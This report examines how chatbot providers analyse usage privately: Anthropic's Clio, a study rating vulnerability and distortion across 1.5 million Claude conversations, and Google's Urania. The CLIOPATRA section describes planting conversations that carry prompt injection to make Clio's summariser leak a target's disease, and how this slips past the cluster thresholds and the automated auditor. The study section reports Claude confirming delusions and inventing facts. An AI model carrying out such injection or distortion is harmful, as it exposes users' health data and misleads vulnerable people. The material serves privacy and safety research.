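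Clio is cheap to run. Anthropic estimated that processing 100,000 conversations would cost $48.81 at 2024 prices, including $45.00 for the first step, extracting facets. At that rate, the invented service could process a sample of 1 million conversations for about $490, or a full week's 100 million conversations for about $49,000.

### What Anthropic says now

Anthropic's policy page, *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?*, still uses the old name and describes much the same design. According to the page, research runs apply minimum thresholds and automated checks, without giving employees access to raw conversations. The page gives no new accuracy figures.

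According to the 2026 documents, Anthropic let three outside groups, at Stanford, Oxford and the AI evaluation organisation METR, design their own studies. Each group wrote questions for about 250,000 conversations and received only the resulting categories and counts. Anthropic's staff reviewed every cluster description before sharing it, adding a human check to the four automated layers.

Anthropic also gave the clusters to privacy specialists at Imperial College London, who had two weeks to try to identify users. They identified nobody, but they linked one cluster to a popular open-source software project by its distinctive wording. In response, Anthropic plans to raise the minimum number of users per cluster substantially. A higher minimum protects people better but makes small groups harder to see. The specialists worked only from published material. The academic attack CLIOPATRA instead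 plants conversations in the data, which Anthropic considers impractical.

In the same appendix, Anthropic says that nobody should cite the 2024 accuracy figures, which cover facets about a conversation's topic, for facets about a user's emotional state. It also warns that two runs on the same data produce different clusters, so a cluster's size is a poor measure of how common something is. For counting, it recommends questions with fixed answers.

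A badly worded question can also create a false pattern. If the question for a facet is what is wrong in each conversation, and "nothing" isn't an allowed answer, Claude will report a problem in every one. The same would happen with a question about what makes each user vulnerable. These errors are hard to catch because nobody reads the conversations behind the categories.

### Looking for the homebound group

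Suppose the invented service runs Clio on a random sample of 1 million of its 100 million weekly conversations. The homebound, chronically ill users hold 800,000 conversations a week, so about 8,000 of these will be in the sample. If 5% of those mention being homebound, that leaves about 400 conversations in the sample of 1 million.

In an ordinary run, those 400 would be scattered across clusters about letters, recipes, medicines, television and other topics. The summaries would omit many of the mentions, because the user's task is rarely about being housebound. The remaining mentions would probably not affect a cluster's title. If 10 of the 1,000 summaries in a cluster about insurance appeals mentioned being housebound, the naming model, which receives a random 50 of the 1,000, would receive an average of 0.5 summaries that mentioned it. Its instructions also require a title that reflects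 most of the summaries, not just one or two.

Anthropic says that Clio finds patterns across many conversations and is not useful for rare patterns, even very important ones. It also says that Clio can't prove that a pattern is absent. An analyst who saw no cluster about homebound people could not conclude that the service had no homebound users.

Sampling also hides heavy use. The homebound users have four times as many conversations as everyone else over the whole week, but in a 1% sample, those who appear would average about 1.2 each, compared with about 1.05 for everyone else. Anthropic encountered the same effect in its study *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025), where no category averaged more than 1.15 conversations per user. Anthropic noted that heavy users might still exist, but did not analyse the data by user.

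A facet written for this purpose would work much better. The analyst could ask a yes-or-no question about every conversation: "Does the user say that illness or disability keeps them at home?" Clio already has a screening step for this kind of question. Before the 2024 American elections, Anthropic used it to select conversations about politics and voting, then clustered only those. Anthropic researchers later searched 1.5 million conversations for signs that Claude was disempowering users.

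In the invented service, the screening question could bring together the 400 scattered conversations. They would come from several hundred people, probably enough to pass an aggregation threshold. Clustering them by task could then show what housebound people ask for most, and another facet could show how often Claude suggests a clinic visit they can't make. The group's other 7,600 conversations would still be missed because they never mention being housebound.

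Claude would also wrongly answer yes to the question for some conversations outside the group. If it did so for only 0.1% of the other 992,000 conversations in the sample, that would add 992 conversations to the 400 from the group, and only 29% of the selected conversations would come from the group.

Real screening questions are probably less accurate than that. For the 2025 study of emotional support, three people labelled 100 conversations and compared their labels with Claude's. Anthropic's *Appendix to "How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship"* (2025) reports agreement on 93.9% of answers about whether a conversation was mainly for producing content, and 84.3% of answers about its emotional type. Some disagreements reflect vague categories rather than mistakes, since the human raters also found the boundaries difficult. "Housebound" is a narrower idea than "coaching",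 so a question about it might be answered more accurately.

### Conversations about illness and people who are ill

Many people write about an illness that they don't have. A daughter may ask about her father's dialysis, a nursing student may be writing an essay on it, and a nurse may need a leaflet for patients. Clustering by topic would group these conversations because they are all about the same illness.

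*How people use Copilot for Health* (Costa-Gomes, Tolmachev et al., 2026) measured some of this mixture in more than 500,000 health conversations with Microsoft's chatbot. In one in seven conversations about symptoms or conditions, the user asked on behalf of someone else, such as a child, parent or partner. In more than 40% of all the health conversations, users asked for general information, which may not have been for their own needs. Academic work and medical paperwork were separate categories, and both were much more common on desktop computers than on phones. Device type could therefore help separate patients from students and professionals, but many patients also use desktop computers.

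If carers also wrote one in seven of the conversations about housebound people, there would be about 67 conversations from carers in addition to the 400 in which users describe themselves. The real share could be higher, because people too ill to go out may also be too ill to type.

Asking Claude a more careful question helps only partly. In its study of emotional support, Anthropic told Claude not to count conversations *about* counselling, such as requests to draft business plans or case summaries for counsellors. The resulting counselling category still mixed people working through anxiety, chronic symptoms or stress at work with people developing mental health skills or preparing clinical documents.

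A group of conversations about one illness can include carers, students and nurses as well as patients, and how much this matters depends on what the provider plans to do. If Claude gives wrong advice about home dialysis, the patient is in danger whether the patient or a daughter asked, so the provider should correct the answer for both. But counting everyone in the group would overestimate the number of homebound users. Contacting them all would be worse, because many of the messages would go to people who aren't ill.

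One way to tell patients from everyone else is to look beyond a single message. People on Twitter often mention diseases they don't have, so *Did You Really Just Have a Heart Attack?* (2018) also used each user's previous and next posts. The reasoning was that someone who really is ill will probably write related things before and after. A chatbot provider could do something similar, but it would have to link each person's conversations. The more accurately it separated patients from carers, the closer it would come to individual detection.

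### Research runs and safety runs

In safety runs, Anthropic staff can already trace Clio's findings to individual accounts. These runs omit the aggregation thresholds and the auditor that Anthropic applies in research runs, where analysts see only descriptions of groups. Anthropic restricts access to a small number of authorised people and says it takes no automatic action based on clusters alone.

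Safety runs can detect patterns that checking each conversation separately would miss. Clio found many accounts asking Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but together they revealed a coordinated spam operation. Staff investigated the accounts and removed them. A minimum cluster size could have hidden a smaller operation, and without account names in the description, staff would not have known which accounts to remove.

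When Anthropic finds violations of its rules in research runs, it passes the aggregated results to its Safeguards team as standard practice. The team receives a description rather than a list of users, but it could use that description to decide what to look for in a safety run.

The enforcement cases in the 2024 paper concern people who broke the rules, not people who needed help. But the 1-to-5 scale that Claude used to rate how worrying a conversation was also covered risk to the user. Possible self-harm was an example of a 4, "Very concerning. Likely needs review." A provider could use the same system for protective profiling by changing the question and keeping the link to accounts. With the yes-or-no question about being housebound, a research run would report what housebound people ask about, while a safety run could also provide their accounts.

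For the invented service, such a list would be cheap but inaccurate. Having Claude answer the question for all 100 million conversations in a week would cost about $49,000. If Claude caught every real mention, and each conversation from a homebound user had a 5% chance of containing one, about 17,400 of the 20,000 people in the group would end up on the list. About 98,800 other people would also be on it, assuming the same 0.1% error rate as before. Only 15% of the accounts on the list would belong to the group, compared with 29% of the selected conversations. The proportion is lower because homebound users often mention their situation more than once, so several correct answers can identify the same person, while nearly every wrong answer adds a different person.

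## Searching 1.5 million Claude conversations for signs of vulnerability

The closest published attempt to find where risk is concentrated among chatbot users is *Who's in Charge?*. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used Clio to look for conversations in which Claude might distort a person's beliefs or take over their decisions. They also rated how vulnerable each user seemed to be.

### Seven ratings for each conversation

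The researchers randomly sampled 1,499,397 Claude.ai conversations between 12 and 19 December 2025. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, discarded those that were clearly technical or factual, leaving 110,233, or 7.35%. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each remaining conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe on seven scales. Three scales cover kinds of distortion, and four cover "amplifying factors", which do no harm in themselves but might make distortion more likely.

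| Scale | What a severe rating means | Severe conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion potential | Claude confirms a delusion or invents facts | 1 in 1,300 (0.076%) |
| Value judgement distortion potential | The user leaves moral judgements to Claude | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion potential | The user leaves many personal decisions to Claude | 1 in 6,000 |
| Vulnerability | The user is in acute crisis, in danger or completely isolated | 1 in 300 |
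| Attachment | The user's sense of self depends on Claude | 1 in 1,200 |
| Reliance and dependency | The user can't function without Claude | 1 in 2,500 |
| Authority projection | The user submits to Claude as a master or deity | 1 in 3,900 |

The first three scales measure only *potential* because a transcript rarely shows what someone went on to believe or do. Users showed signs of having adopted a false belief in 0.048% of conversations, and of having acted on Claude's guidance against their own judgement in 0.018%. The true rates are probably higher, since people who regret following Claude's advice may never come back to say so.

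The risk depended heavily on the topic. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, compared with about 5% for healthcare and wellness and less than 1% for software development. A chart in Anthropic's summary of the research shows slightly higher figures for the first two topics, about 9.5% and 5.6%. With either set of figures, a provider that treated every health conversation as risky would be wrong about 19 times in 20 by this measure.

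Moderate or severe potential for distortion was generally more common when the user seemed more vulnerable, and so were cases where the distortion seemed to have happened. This is evidence for looking at vulnerable users first, but the rating method may produce part of the link. The researchers told the model to rate reality distortion as more severe when the stakes were high, and their examples of high stakes included medical treatment and mental health crises. A person in crisis would therefore tend to score higher on both scales, even if Claude flattered them no more than it flatters anyone else.

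### How far to trust the ratings

To check the ratings, one person rated 50 English-language conversations that users had sent to Anthropic as feedback, scoring each on seven scales. Opus 4.5 chose the same level as the human for 74.29% of the 350 ratings and came within one level for 96.29%.

The second figure is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems, because on a four-level scale, a model that answered "mild" every time would be within one level of every human label except "severe". An error of one level can also change the results a lot. About 1 in 55 conversations were rated as moderate vulnerability, so if a tenth of those should have been rated severe, the severe rate would rise from 0.3% to almost 0.5%.

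The researchers chose many of the 50 conversations because an earlier version of the software had rated them severe. This helped them test the rarer ratings, but they could learn little from it about how often the model would wrongly rate an ordinary conversation severe. When only 1 conversation in 300 gets a severe rating, a small false positive rate could account for many of those ratings.

The screening model erred in the other direction, discarding some conversations it should have kept. In a test on 5,000 feedback conversations, it discarded about 9% of those that Opus 4.5 rated moderate or severe on an amplifying factor, and about 12% of those with moderate or severe distortion potential. Sharma and colleagues present their results as a broad picture rather than precise estimates.

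### What the vulnerable conversations contained

Clio sorted the 31,222 conversations with moderate or severe vulnerability into 562 clusters, averaging about 56 conversations each. Isolation, relationship crises and other social problems were the most common sources of vulnerability. Mental health problems were also very common, followed by money or housing problems and physical illness.

Severe cases usually involved several crises at once. One cluster describes people facing combinations of bereavement, medical emergencies, caring duties, legal proceedings and financial collapse. Another, titled "Complete Isolation with AI as Sole Support", describes people who had no human support and called the AI their only outlet. Some could not get out of bed, work or look after themselves.

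Most of the vulnerable users still had some support, though with gaps. A complete collapse of support was rare in these clusters, but more common in the 3,850 conversations that showed moderate or severe *reliance* on Claude. In about 25% of those (roughly 960 conversations, or 0.06% of the whole sample), other support was absent, estranged or rejected. This estimate is rough because Opus 4.5 classified the 70 cluster descriptions, not the individual conversations, so every conversation in a cluster was counted the same way.

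One of the reliance clusters closely resembles a high-exposure group. Its users consulted Claude about every health decision, often several times a day and at unusual hours. They asked whether they could eat something, which medicine to take or whether to call an ambulance, and some sent readings of their vital signs. Most had some contact with healthcare providers but put off consulting them because Claude answered at once.

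One cluster with a moderate vulnerability rating consists of long role-plays about characters in distress. For most of these users, it was unclear whether the story related to their own lives.

### Whether the ratings would find homebound or ill users

The researchers gave the model sample cases for each level of vulnerability. Several involve illness or isolation, so the scale would detect these kinds of vulnerability.

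| Sample case | Vulnerability |
|---|---|
| Has managed type 1 diabetes for 15 years and wants help with meal planning | None |
| Works remotely, sees a few close friends occasionally and prefers it that way | None |
| Has fibromyalgia, a good specialist and a supportive partner | Mild |
| Has migraines almost every day, a stressful job and no friends in a new city | Moderate |
| Gave up work to care around the clock for a mother with advanced Alzheimer's | Moderate |
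| Has no friends or family contact and goes weeks without a real conversation | Severe |

The scale measures distress and lack of support, not illness. The instructions give more weight to a user's expressed distress than to their objective circumstances, which avoids treating everyone with a disability as fragile. But suppose a homebound man calmly asks whether he can take two heart drugs together. A wrong answer would be just as dangerous to him as to someone who was panicking, yet he would probably be rated "none", or the screening model might discard his question as factual.

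The scale would also pick up many people who are neither ill nor homebound. The daughter of the woman with Alzheimer's gets a moderate rating for her own exhaustion. Being unable to leave the house counts towards a severe rating, but depression, fear or an injury could keep someone at home as easily as a long illness.

In the invented service, a severe rate of 1 in 300 would mean about 333,000 severe conversations a week. Suppose 5% of the homebound, chronically ill users' conversations were severe, fifteen times the rate for the whole service. These 40,000 conversations would still make up only 12% of the severe ones. The provider could use the ratings to find many people in serious trouble, but it would need a separate question about being homebound to find this group.

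### Counting conversations and counting people

Sharma and colleagues write that privacy restrictions limited them to analyzing single conversations. They could not tell whether two severe conversations came from the same person, so a rate of 1 in 300 conversations doesn't mean a rate of 1 in 300 users. The table shows two extreme possibilities for the invented service.

| | Each severe conversation comes from a different user | Each affected user has 40 severe conversations |
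|---|---|---|
| Severe conversations a week | 333,000 | 333,000 |
| Users affected | 333,000 | about 8,300 |
| Share of all users | 3.3% | 0.08% |

In the first case, many people have one terrible conversation during the week, and the provider would do the most good by making sure Claude's first response to a crisis is sound. In the second, a small number of people are in constant trouble, and one good response will not be enough. The published results fit either case, or anything between them. So does the researchers' projection that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would see about 300,000 a day involving severe vulnerability.

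Reading one conversation at a time also makes reliance harder to detect. One sample case for moderate reliance is a person who discusses the same relationship conflict in 15 to 20 conversations over three months. The model would be given only one of these, so it would detect the pattern only if the user mentioned it.

A provider could count people instead, as OpenAI's team did when it attached classifier labels to each user's internal identifier. The provider could publish only a table of how many users had one, five or twenty severe conversations in a month, but it would have to keep a record of each account's severe ratings, at least temporarily, to produce that table. Anthropic says its safeguards work mainly on single exchanges, and that studying disempowerment at the user level could help it respond to sustained patterns.

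Anthropic's later study *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) started with 1 million conversations from March and April 2026 and filtered them for unique users, which left about 639,000. This keeps a heavy user from being counted many times, but one conversation is a poor test of a person's circumstances. If a homebound user mentions being homebound in 2 of 40 conversations, a randomly chosen conversation has only a 5% chance of including it.

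About 38,000 of the 639,000 people asked what they should do in their personal lives, and 27% of those questions were about health and wellness. Some people told Claude they were using it because they could not reach or afford a professional, but Anthropic doesn't report how many. It reports that 22% mentioned having sought support elsewhere, though the other 78% may have had support without mentioning it.

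### Whether vulnerability is increasing

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so to look further back, Sharma and colleagues used 563,612 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down between October 2024 and November 2025. Distortion potential and all four amplifying factors became more common over this period, rising sharply around June 2025. Vulnerability grew the most, and by November about 4% of the rated conversations showed it at a moderate level.

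There are several possible explanations:

- **New models.** The increase came at around the time Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4. But it built up over several months, where a change in the models alone should have produced a sudden jump.
- **Different topics.** People talked more about relationships, health and other high-risk subjects. This can't be the whole explanation, because the rates also rose within those subjects.
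- **More openness.** People may have become more comfortable telling Claude about their troubles, without having more troubles than before.
- **Different feedback.** As Claude made fewer basic mistakes, fewer people may have sent complaints about them, which would leave emotional conversations as a larger share of the total.
- **More hardship.** Users' lives may really have become harder, but the researchers consider this unlikely because they see no reason for vulnerability in the population to follow such a clear trend.

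The ratings give some support to the feedback explanation, since the share of thumbs up rose from 75.7% to 83.6% over the whole period. But it rose only from 81.5% to 82.3% between May and June 2025, so a drop in complaints can't fully explain the sharp increase around then. The researchers do not settle on one cause. A provider that tracked a high-exposure group this way would have the same difficulty, because the group might seem to grow when its members had only become more open.

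The feedback data also show that a provider can't rely on complaints to find people at risk. Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe distortion potential. Ratings fell below average for conversations in which users seemed to regret acting on Claude's guidance, but users who had adopted a false belief still rated theirs above average.

### Other studies of Claude users

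Anthropic's 2025 study of emotional support also used Clio, but it sorted conversations by what people wanted from Claude, not by the state they were in. Of 4,459,238 conversations from April 2025, Anthropic classed 131,484, or 2.9%, as affective, meaning that people sought relationship advice, coaching, counselling, companionship, or romantic or sexual role-play. Companionship and role-play together made up less than 0.5% of all conversations.

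This 2.9% is close to the 2.1% of conversations that Sharma and colleagues rated moderately or severely vulnerable, but the two figures measure different things. Someone who asks how to word an apology to a friend may not be in trouble, and someone in serious trouble may only want help with a form. The 2025 categories also deliberately excluded requests for medical information. When Anthropic checked 116,015 conversations, it found that 14% of the emotionally significant ones fell outside its categories, and that these often involved such requests. The 2.9% could therefore miss a frightened patient asking about a scan result.

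People's language usually became slightly more positive between the start and end of an affective conversation. Anthropic calls the lack of clear negative spirals reassuring but does not claim any lasting benefit. The thumbs-up ratings in the later study are another reason for caution, since people can leave a conversation both pleased and misled. The 2025 study also did not examine extreme use, so it can't show whether some people depended on Claude for company every day.

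Researchers can follow people without secretly linking their conversations if they ask for permission. Anthropic's *Wellbeing and AI use* (December 2026), which reports on a survey of Claude users, found that wellbeing tended to be more closely linked to how people approached AI than to how much they used Claude. This is further evidence against using hours alone to find people at risk. *Anthropic Study of 2,000 Claude Users* (Faisal, 2026) says the researchers surveyed 2,192 people in March, matched their answers with usage data, and surveyed 624 of them again in September.

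With users' permission, researchers can also read the conversations themselves. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) examines emotional overreliance in 155 transcripts from users of the companion services Replika and Character.AI. The transcripts came from an earlier survey of 303 users, in which 167 agreed to share their conversations and 130 provided usable ones. A sample of that size can show what overreliance looks like in people who agreed to take part. But in the invented service, only 1 user in 500 is homebound and chronically ill, so a random sample of 130 users would probably include no one in that group.

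## CLIOPATRA and Urania: how usage summaries leak and how to limit it

Anthropic can publish studies like these because outsiders see only descriptions of clusters. This protects users only if the descriptions reveal nothing about any one person in a cluster. Clio's four layers of protection have no mathematical guarantee, and researchers have since bypassed all four in a test copy of Clio. Urania, a Google system, has a mathematical guarantee, but its summaries are vaguer and it protects the heaviest users least.

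### An attack that plants conversations

*CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) considers an attacker who wants to find out what illness a particular person has. The attacker already knows the person's age, gender and one symptom, perhaps from social media or a friend. The attacker also knows which models the system uses, its minimum cluster size, and a list of diseases the person might have. The attacker can't see other users' conversations, but can open accounts, write anything in them, and read the published cluster descriptions.

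The attacker writes a batch of conversations that resemble the one the target probably had, so that Clio will put them in the same cluster as the target's. The planted conversations also contain instructions to Clio's language models (*prompt injection*) to keep medical details they might otherwise leave out. If the attack works, the cluster's description includes the target's disease.

An attacker can exploit the aggregation threshold that is meant to protect the target. Suppose the minimum is 50 conversations and the attacker plants 49. Clio would discard a cluster containing only those 49, so if a description appears, at least one other conversation must have joined them, and it is probably the target's. Clio also requires a minimum number of accounts, so the attacker would need to spread the planted conversations across several accounts.

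The team tested the attack on its own copy of Clio, not on Anthropic's live system. It mixed each target conversation with 1,000 real ones from WildChat, a public collection. For ethical reasons, it used 100 artificial target conversations, which Claude wrote from synthetic patient records. The team told Claude to mention the patient's age, gender, symptoms and medical history, which made the attack easier, since many real messages leave out some of these facts. In some examples, the patient was the user's father, friend or daughter, so the leaked illness wasn't always the user's own.

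The table shows results for four model families. A language model given only the age, gender and symptom guessed the disease correctly for 22% of targets.

| Models running the copy of Clio | Correct, using a text search | Correct, using a language model to read the descriptions | Targets for whom the text search found a disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude (Anthropic) | 34% | 39% | 17% |
| LLaMA (Meta) | 37% | 42% | 20% |
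| Gemma (Google) | 37% | 44% | 19% |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | 71% | 81% | 65% |

The 71% result came from using the simpler text search against Qwen models, which Clio's instructions were not designed for. The attacker was no stronger than in the 39% result. The Claude figures are the closest to Anthropic's own system, although Anthropic may now use newer models than those tested.

The first two columns also include lucky guesses, because the attacker guessed whenever the descriptions revealed nothing. With Claude models, the text search found a disease for 17 of the 100 targets and was right every time. The other 17 correct answers were guesses. The diseases found by the text search are the more serious leak, because the attacker could be confident in them.

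The attack worked less often when Clio had more conversations to sort, because the planted ones were less likely to end up in the target's cluster. With Claude models and an attacker who knew five symptoms, it found the disease for 26% of targets among 1,000 conversations, 8% among 10,000 and 2% among 100,000. At 100,000, every answer it gave was still correct, while guessing would have been right for about half of those people. Anthropic's published studies used between 250,000 and several million conversations, so the attack would probably work even less often on them.

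### Why the safeguards missed it

In 49 of the 100 target conversations, the first layer of protection failed before the attacker did anything, because Claude 3 Haiku left the disease in its summary. The model's instructions concern identifying details, and a disease alone doesn't identify anyone.

The automated auditor also misses these leaks. Annamalai and colleagues gave it 163 cluster descriptions from which the attack had correctly extracted a disease. It flagged none of them and gave more than half the top privacy score of 5. An attacker who already knows which man they are looking for can learn his disease from a description of a 47-year-old man with lung cancer, even though the description seems anonymous because it fits thousands of men.

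Human reviewers might notice a strange description, so CLIOPATRA also tests a version of the attack that disguises the disease as part of an ordinary request. Only about 15% of the descriptions Claude models wrote in response mentioned an age, gender or symptom. The disguised version still found the disease for 25% of targets, compared with 26% for the undisguised version.

### How practical the attack is

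The team reported the problem to Anthropic, which acknowledged the risk and said it was exploring better filtering and tighter access. In its 2026 appendix, Anthropic calls planting conversations possible but "far out of proportion to the reward". It publishes a study's dates only afterwards, so an attacker would not know when to plant conversations or what the researchers were asking. The conversations would also have to be picked by random sampling and pass a human review.

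Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers now help design the studies, so these researchers or their acquaintances could know the questions in advance. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) also announced the public release of the cluster data from all three outside projects. The team thinks Clio's privacy now depends mainly on how hard it is to insert a very large number of conversations, and says malicious actors already do this routinely.

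Random sampling makes an attack harder, but it protects heavy users less than other people. If the invented service samples 1 million of its 100 million weekly conversations for analysis, an attacker has to plant about 4,900 to get an average of 49 into the sample. Each of the target's conversations has only a 1% chance of being included. But a homebound user who mentions the same illness in all 40 of their weekly conversations has a 33% chance that at least one is included, compared with about 10% for someone who mentions it in 10.

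Even against that heavy user, the attack would succeed less than 1% of the time if it worked as rarely as it did among 100,000 conversations. Anthropic's judgement therefore seems reasonable for an attack on one chosen person. It is less reassuring if an attacker can target thousands of people at once and does not care whose illness they discover. Annamalai and colleagues leave that kind of attack to future work.

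### Leaks without an attacker

Descriptions can also leak private information by accident, most obviously when they quote users. For *CanaryBench*, a researcher at Adobe generated 3,000 artificial conversations and planted made-up email addresses, phone numbers and other unique strings in about 60% of them. Software then clustered the conversations and described each cluster by quoting a few examples. Of the 52 clusters that contained planted strings, 50 had descriptions that included at least one of those strings.

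The risk to each person was much lower. Only 51 of the 1,835 planted strings (about 3%) leaked, because each description quoted so few conversations. Clio summarizes conversations instead of quoting them, so neither figure is an estimate of how often it leaks.

The researcher then removed clusters with fewer than 25 conversations and deleted anything that looked like an email address, phone number or other planted string. No strings leaked after that, but the test was easy because the software was set up to recognize the planted strings. It would not have caught an identifying description in ordinary words, such as a mention of the only dialysis patient in a village. The number of published clusters also fell from 54 to 32, which is a drawback when the aim is to find a small group.

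### What differential privacy guarantees

Better filters might stop CLIOPATRA but miss the next attack. Differential privacy limits the effect of every conversation, whatever it says and whoever wrote it. Let D and D′ be two collections of conversations that are identical except that one has an extra conversation. A method M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs:

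> Pr(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × Pr(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

Here, e is about 2.718, ε (epsilon) sets the main limit, and δ (delta) is a small allowance for outputs that break it. If ε and δ were both zero, the output would be equally likely with or without the extra conversation, so it could reveal nothing about that conversation. If ε is 1 and δ is negligible, including the conversation can make any output at most about 2.7 times as likely.

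Suppose a neighbour thinks there is a 10% chance, or odds of 1 to 9, that a woman asked the chatbot about home dialysis. At an epsilon of 1, the published results can raise those odds to at most 2.7 to 9, a chance of about 23%. At an epsilon of 0.1, they can raise the chance to at most about 11%.

The limit still holds if the neighbour has planted thousands of conversations, because those are in both D and D′. A minimum cluster size does not protect against this, because planted conversations count towards the minimum.

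A provider can publish a count privately by adding a random number drawn from a *Laplace distribution*, which usually gives values near zero and occasionally larger ones. If one record can change the count by at most 1, an epsilon of 1 requires noise with a standard deviation of about 1.4. Halving epsilon doubles the noise. The noise does not depend on the count's size, so it hardly affects a count of 100,000 but can hide a count of 2.

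### How Urania works

Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *URANIA*, built a system at Google that does roughly what Clio does, but with this guarantee from start to finish:

1. A language model summarises each conversation, and software turns the summary into an embedding, as in Clio.
2. A private version of k-means finds the cluster centres. It adds noise so that no single conversation can move a centre much, and it releases only the centres. Urania then assigns each conversation to its nearest centre.
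3. Urania counts the conversations in each cluster, adds noise to the count, and skips the cluster if the result is below a threshold.
4. A language model picks up to five keywords for each sampled conversation from a fixed list of about 200. Urania counts the keywords in each cluster, adds noise, and keeps the most common ones.
5. Another language model writes the cluster's title and description from those keywords alone. It never receives a conversation or a summary of one.

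Noise can occasionally push an empty cluster over the threshold. Urania then gives the cluster random keywords, so an analyst may read a description of conversations that never happened.

A planted conversation can do much less in Urania than in Clio. Even if its hidden instructions take over the model that picks keywords, the model can return only five words from the list, and the noise makes it hard to tell whether any one conversation contributed a word. The list must not leak anything either, so Liu and colleagues tried building it from public conversations and, separately, from the private ones with more noise.

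The last step causes no further privacy loss, because anything computed only from private results is equally private. The privacy losses from the other steps add up. If one step has an epsilon of 2 and another has an epsilon of 1, the total is 3. Counting keywords in thousands of clusters causes no more privacy loss than counting them in one, because each conversation belongs to a single cluster.

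### What Urania loses

Liu and colleagues ran Urania on public chatbot conversations and compared its summaries with those from a simplified copy of Clio that had no formal protection. The last column of the table shows the share of the simplified copy's topics that also appeared in Urania's output.

| Epsilon for clustering | Epsilon for keyword counts | Epsilon for cluster sizes | Epsilon for the keyword list | Total epsilon | Topics kept |
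|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 17 | 72% |
| 8 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 46% |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 8 | 27% |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 8% |

Without noise, Urania kept 91% of the topics, so the noise caused most of the loss. The number of clusters fell from about 3,700 in the top row to about 300 in the bottom row. The researchers suspect that the private clustering drops some kinds of conversation entirely, but they could not tell which. Small, unusual groups are probably among the first to disappear.

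Even the strictest setting gives a fairly weak guarantee. With a total epsilon of 5, the neighbour's suspicion could rise from 10% to 94%. This is a worst case, and a real attacker would probably learn much less.

The summaries also became vaguer. When someone asked whether the chatbot spoke Russian, the simplified Clio's title for the conversation was "Russian Language Support and Communication". Urania's was "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology", probably because its list had no keyword for Russian. Urania's summaries would also fail to show a group of housebound people if the list had no suitable keyword.

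A language model comparing pairs of summaries chose Urania's in 62–70% of cases. But when it scored the summaries separately, both systems averaged less than 1.4 out of 5, so even the chosen summaries were generally poor. Liu and colleagues also suspect that people would be more sensitive to the lost detail than the model was.

### Testing Urania's privacy

Liu and colleagues tested how much Urania leaks in practice by making sets of 100 artificial conversations, with one sensitive medical conversation included in half of the sets. They then used a simple detector to identify those sets from the summaries. The detector scored 0.53 against Urania and 0.58 against the simplified Clio, where 0.5 means random guessing and 1 means perfect detection.

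This is weak evidence for Urania, because the detector barely worked even without the protection. With 200 runs, a gap of 0.05 could easily be due to chance. Urania's total epsilon in this test was 21, which in theory allows one conversation to make an output up to 1.3 billion times as likely, so a better detector might succeed where this one failed.

In a Google article, *A differentially private framework for gaining insights into AI chatbot use*, Knop and Liu (2025) write that Urania's guarantee makes it impossible for the language model to reveal sensitive data, for example through prompt injection. Using CLIOPATRA, a tougher test, Annamalai and colleagues found that this depends on epsilon. With Claude models, every disease the attack named was correct against Clio, compared with 65% against Urania at an epsilon of 50 and 48% at an epsilon of 25. With Qwen models, every disease it named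 against Urania was still correct at an epsilon of 50.

The test deliberately put Urania at a disadvantage. The keyword list included every possible disease, the team left out the size threshold, and both values of epsilon were far higher than providers normally use. Peter Kairouz, one of the three CLIOPATRA researchers, also helped create Urania, so the comparison isn't fully independent.

Google has since used Urania with a much smaller epsilon. In *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses…*, Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) analysed 2.1 million conversations in which people made or edited images with Gemini. They published about 800 clusters with a total epsilon of at most 0.04. They focused on popular uses, such as social media trends and advertising, and excluded clusters with fewer than 50 conversations. The study shows that Urania can describe common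 behaviour under a strong privacy guarantee, but the study was not designed to find a small vulnerable group.

### Asking about a group directly

Clusters are a poor tool for finding people by a combination of circumstances, such as users who are both homebound and chronically ill. *SHIP* (2026) presents a newer private system that is partly a response to this problem. It notes that cluster summaries and keyword counts are often too coarse for detailed statistics and do not directly show how attributes combine.

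*Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (Razeghi, 2026) proposes choosing the concepts before looking at the data. Software scores how strongly each conversation relates to each concept, adds up the scores and releases the totals with added noise. An analyst could put "housebound" on the list and get one figure for the whole service, even if the relevant conversations were about letters, recipes and medicines. Because the concepts stay the same, the analyst could also compare the figure from month to month, which is difficult with clusters that change on every run.

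Privacy noise would hardly matter for a question like this. When the hypothetical service screened 1 million conversations for people who said illness kept them at home, it flagged 400 real cases and 992 false ones. At an epsilon of 1, the noise would typically change the total by one or two, while the classifier's errors would be hundreds of times larger.

### Heavy users get the weakest protection

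Urania's guarantee covers each conversation separately, so it is a form of record-level privacy. At an epsilon of 1, one conversation can make an output up to 2.7 times as likely. If someone has 40 conversations in the data, together they can make it up to e^40 times as likely, so the total epsilon for that person is 40. The table, ignoring δ, shows how far the neighbour's 10% suspicion could rise if all of the woman's conversations were about her dialysis.

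| Conversations in the data | Total epsilon, at 1 each | Suspicion could reach | Total epsilon, at 0.04 each | Suspicion could reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 23% | 0.04 | 10.4% |
| 10 | 10 | 99.96% | 0.4 | 14% |
| 40 | 40 | almost 100% | 1.6 | 35% |

At an epsilon of 1 per conversation, the guarantee is worthless for a typical homebound user of the invented service and nearly worthless for an average user. The allowance δ also grows by a factor of more than 10^17 for 40 conversations, so even a tiny starting value becomes meaningless. These are upper limits on what could leak, and the real leak may be far smaller, especially if the conversations are spread over many clusters.

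At an epsilon of 0.04 per conversation, the same person still has meaningful protection. Record-level privacy can therefore protect heavy users, but the provider has to choose an epsilon small enough for the heaviest of them.

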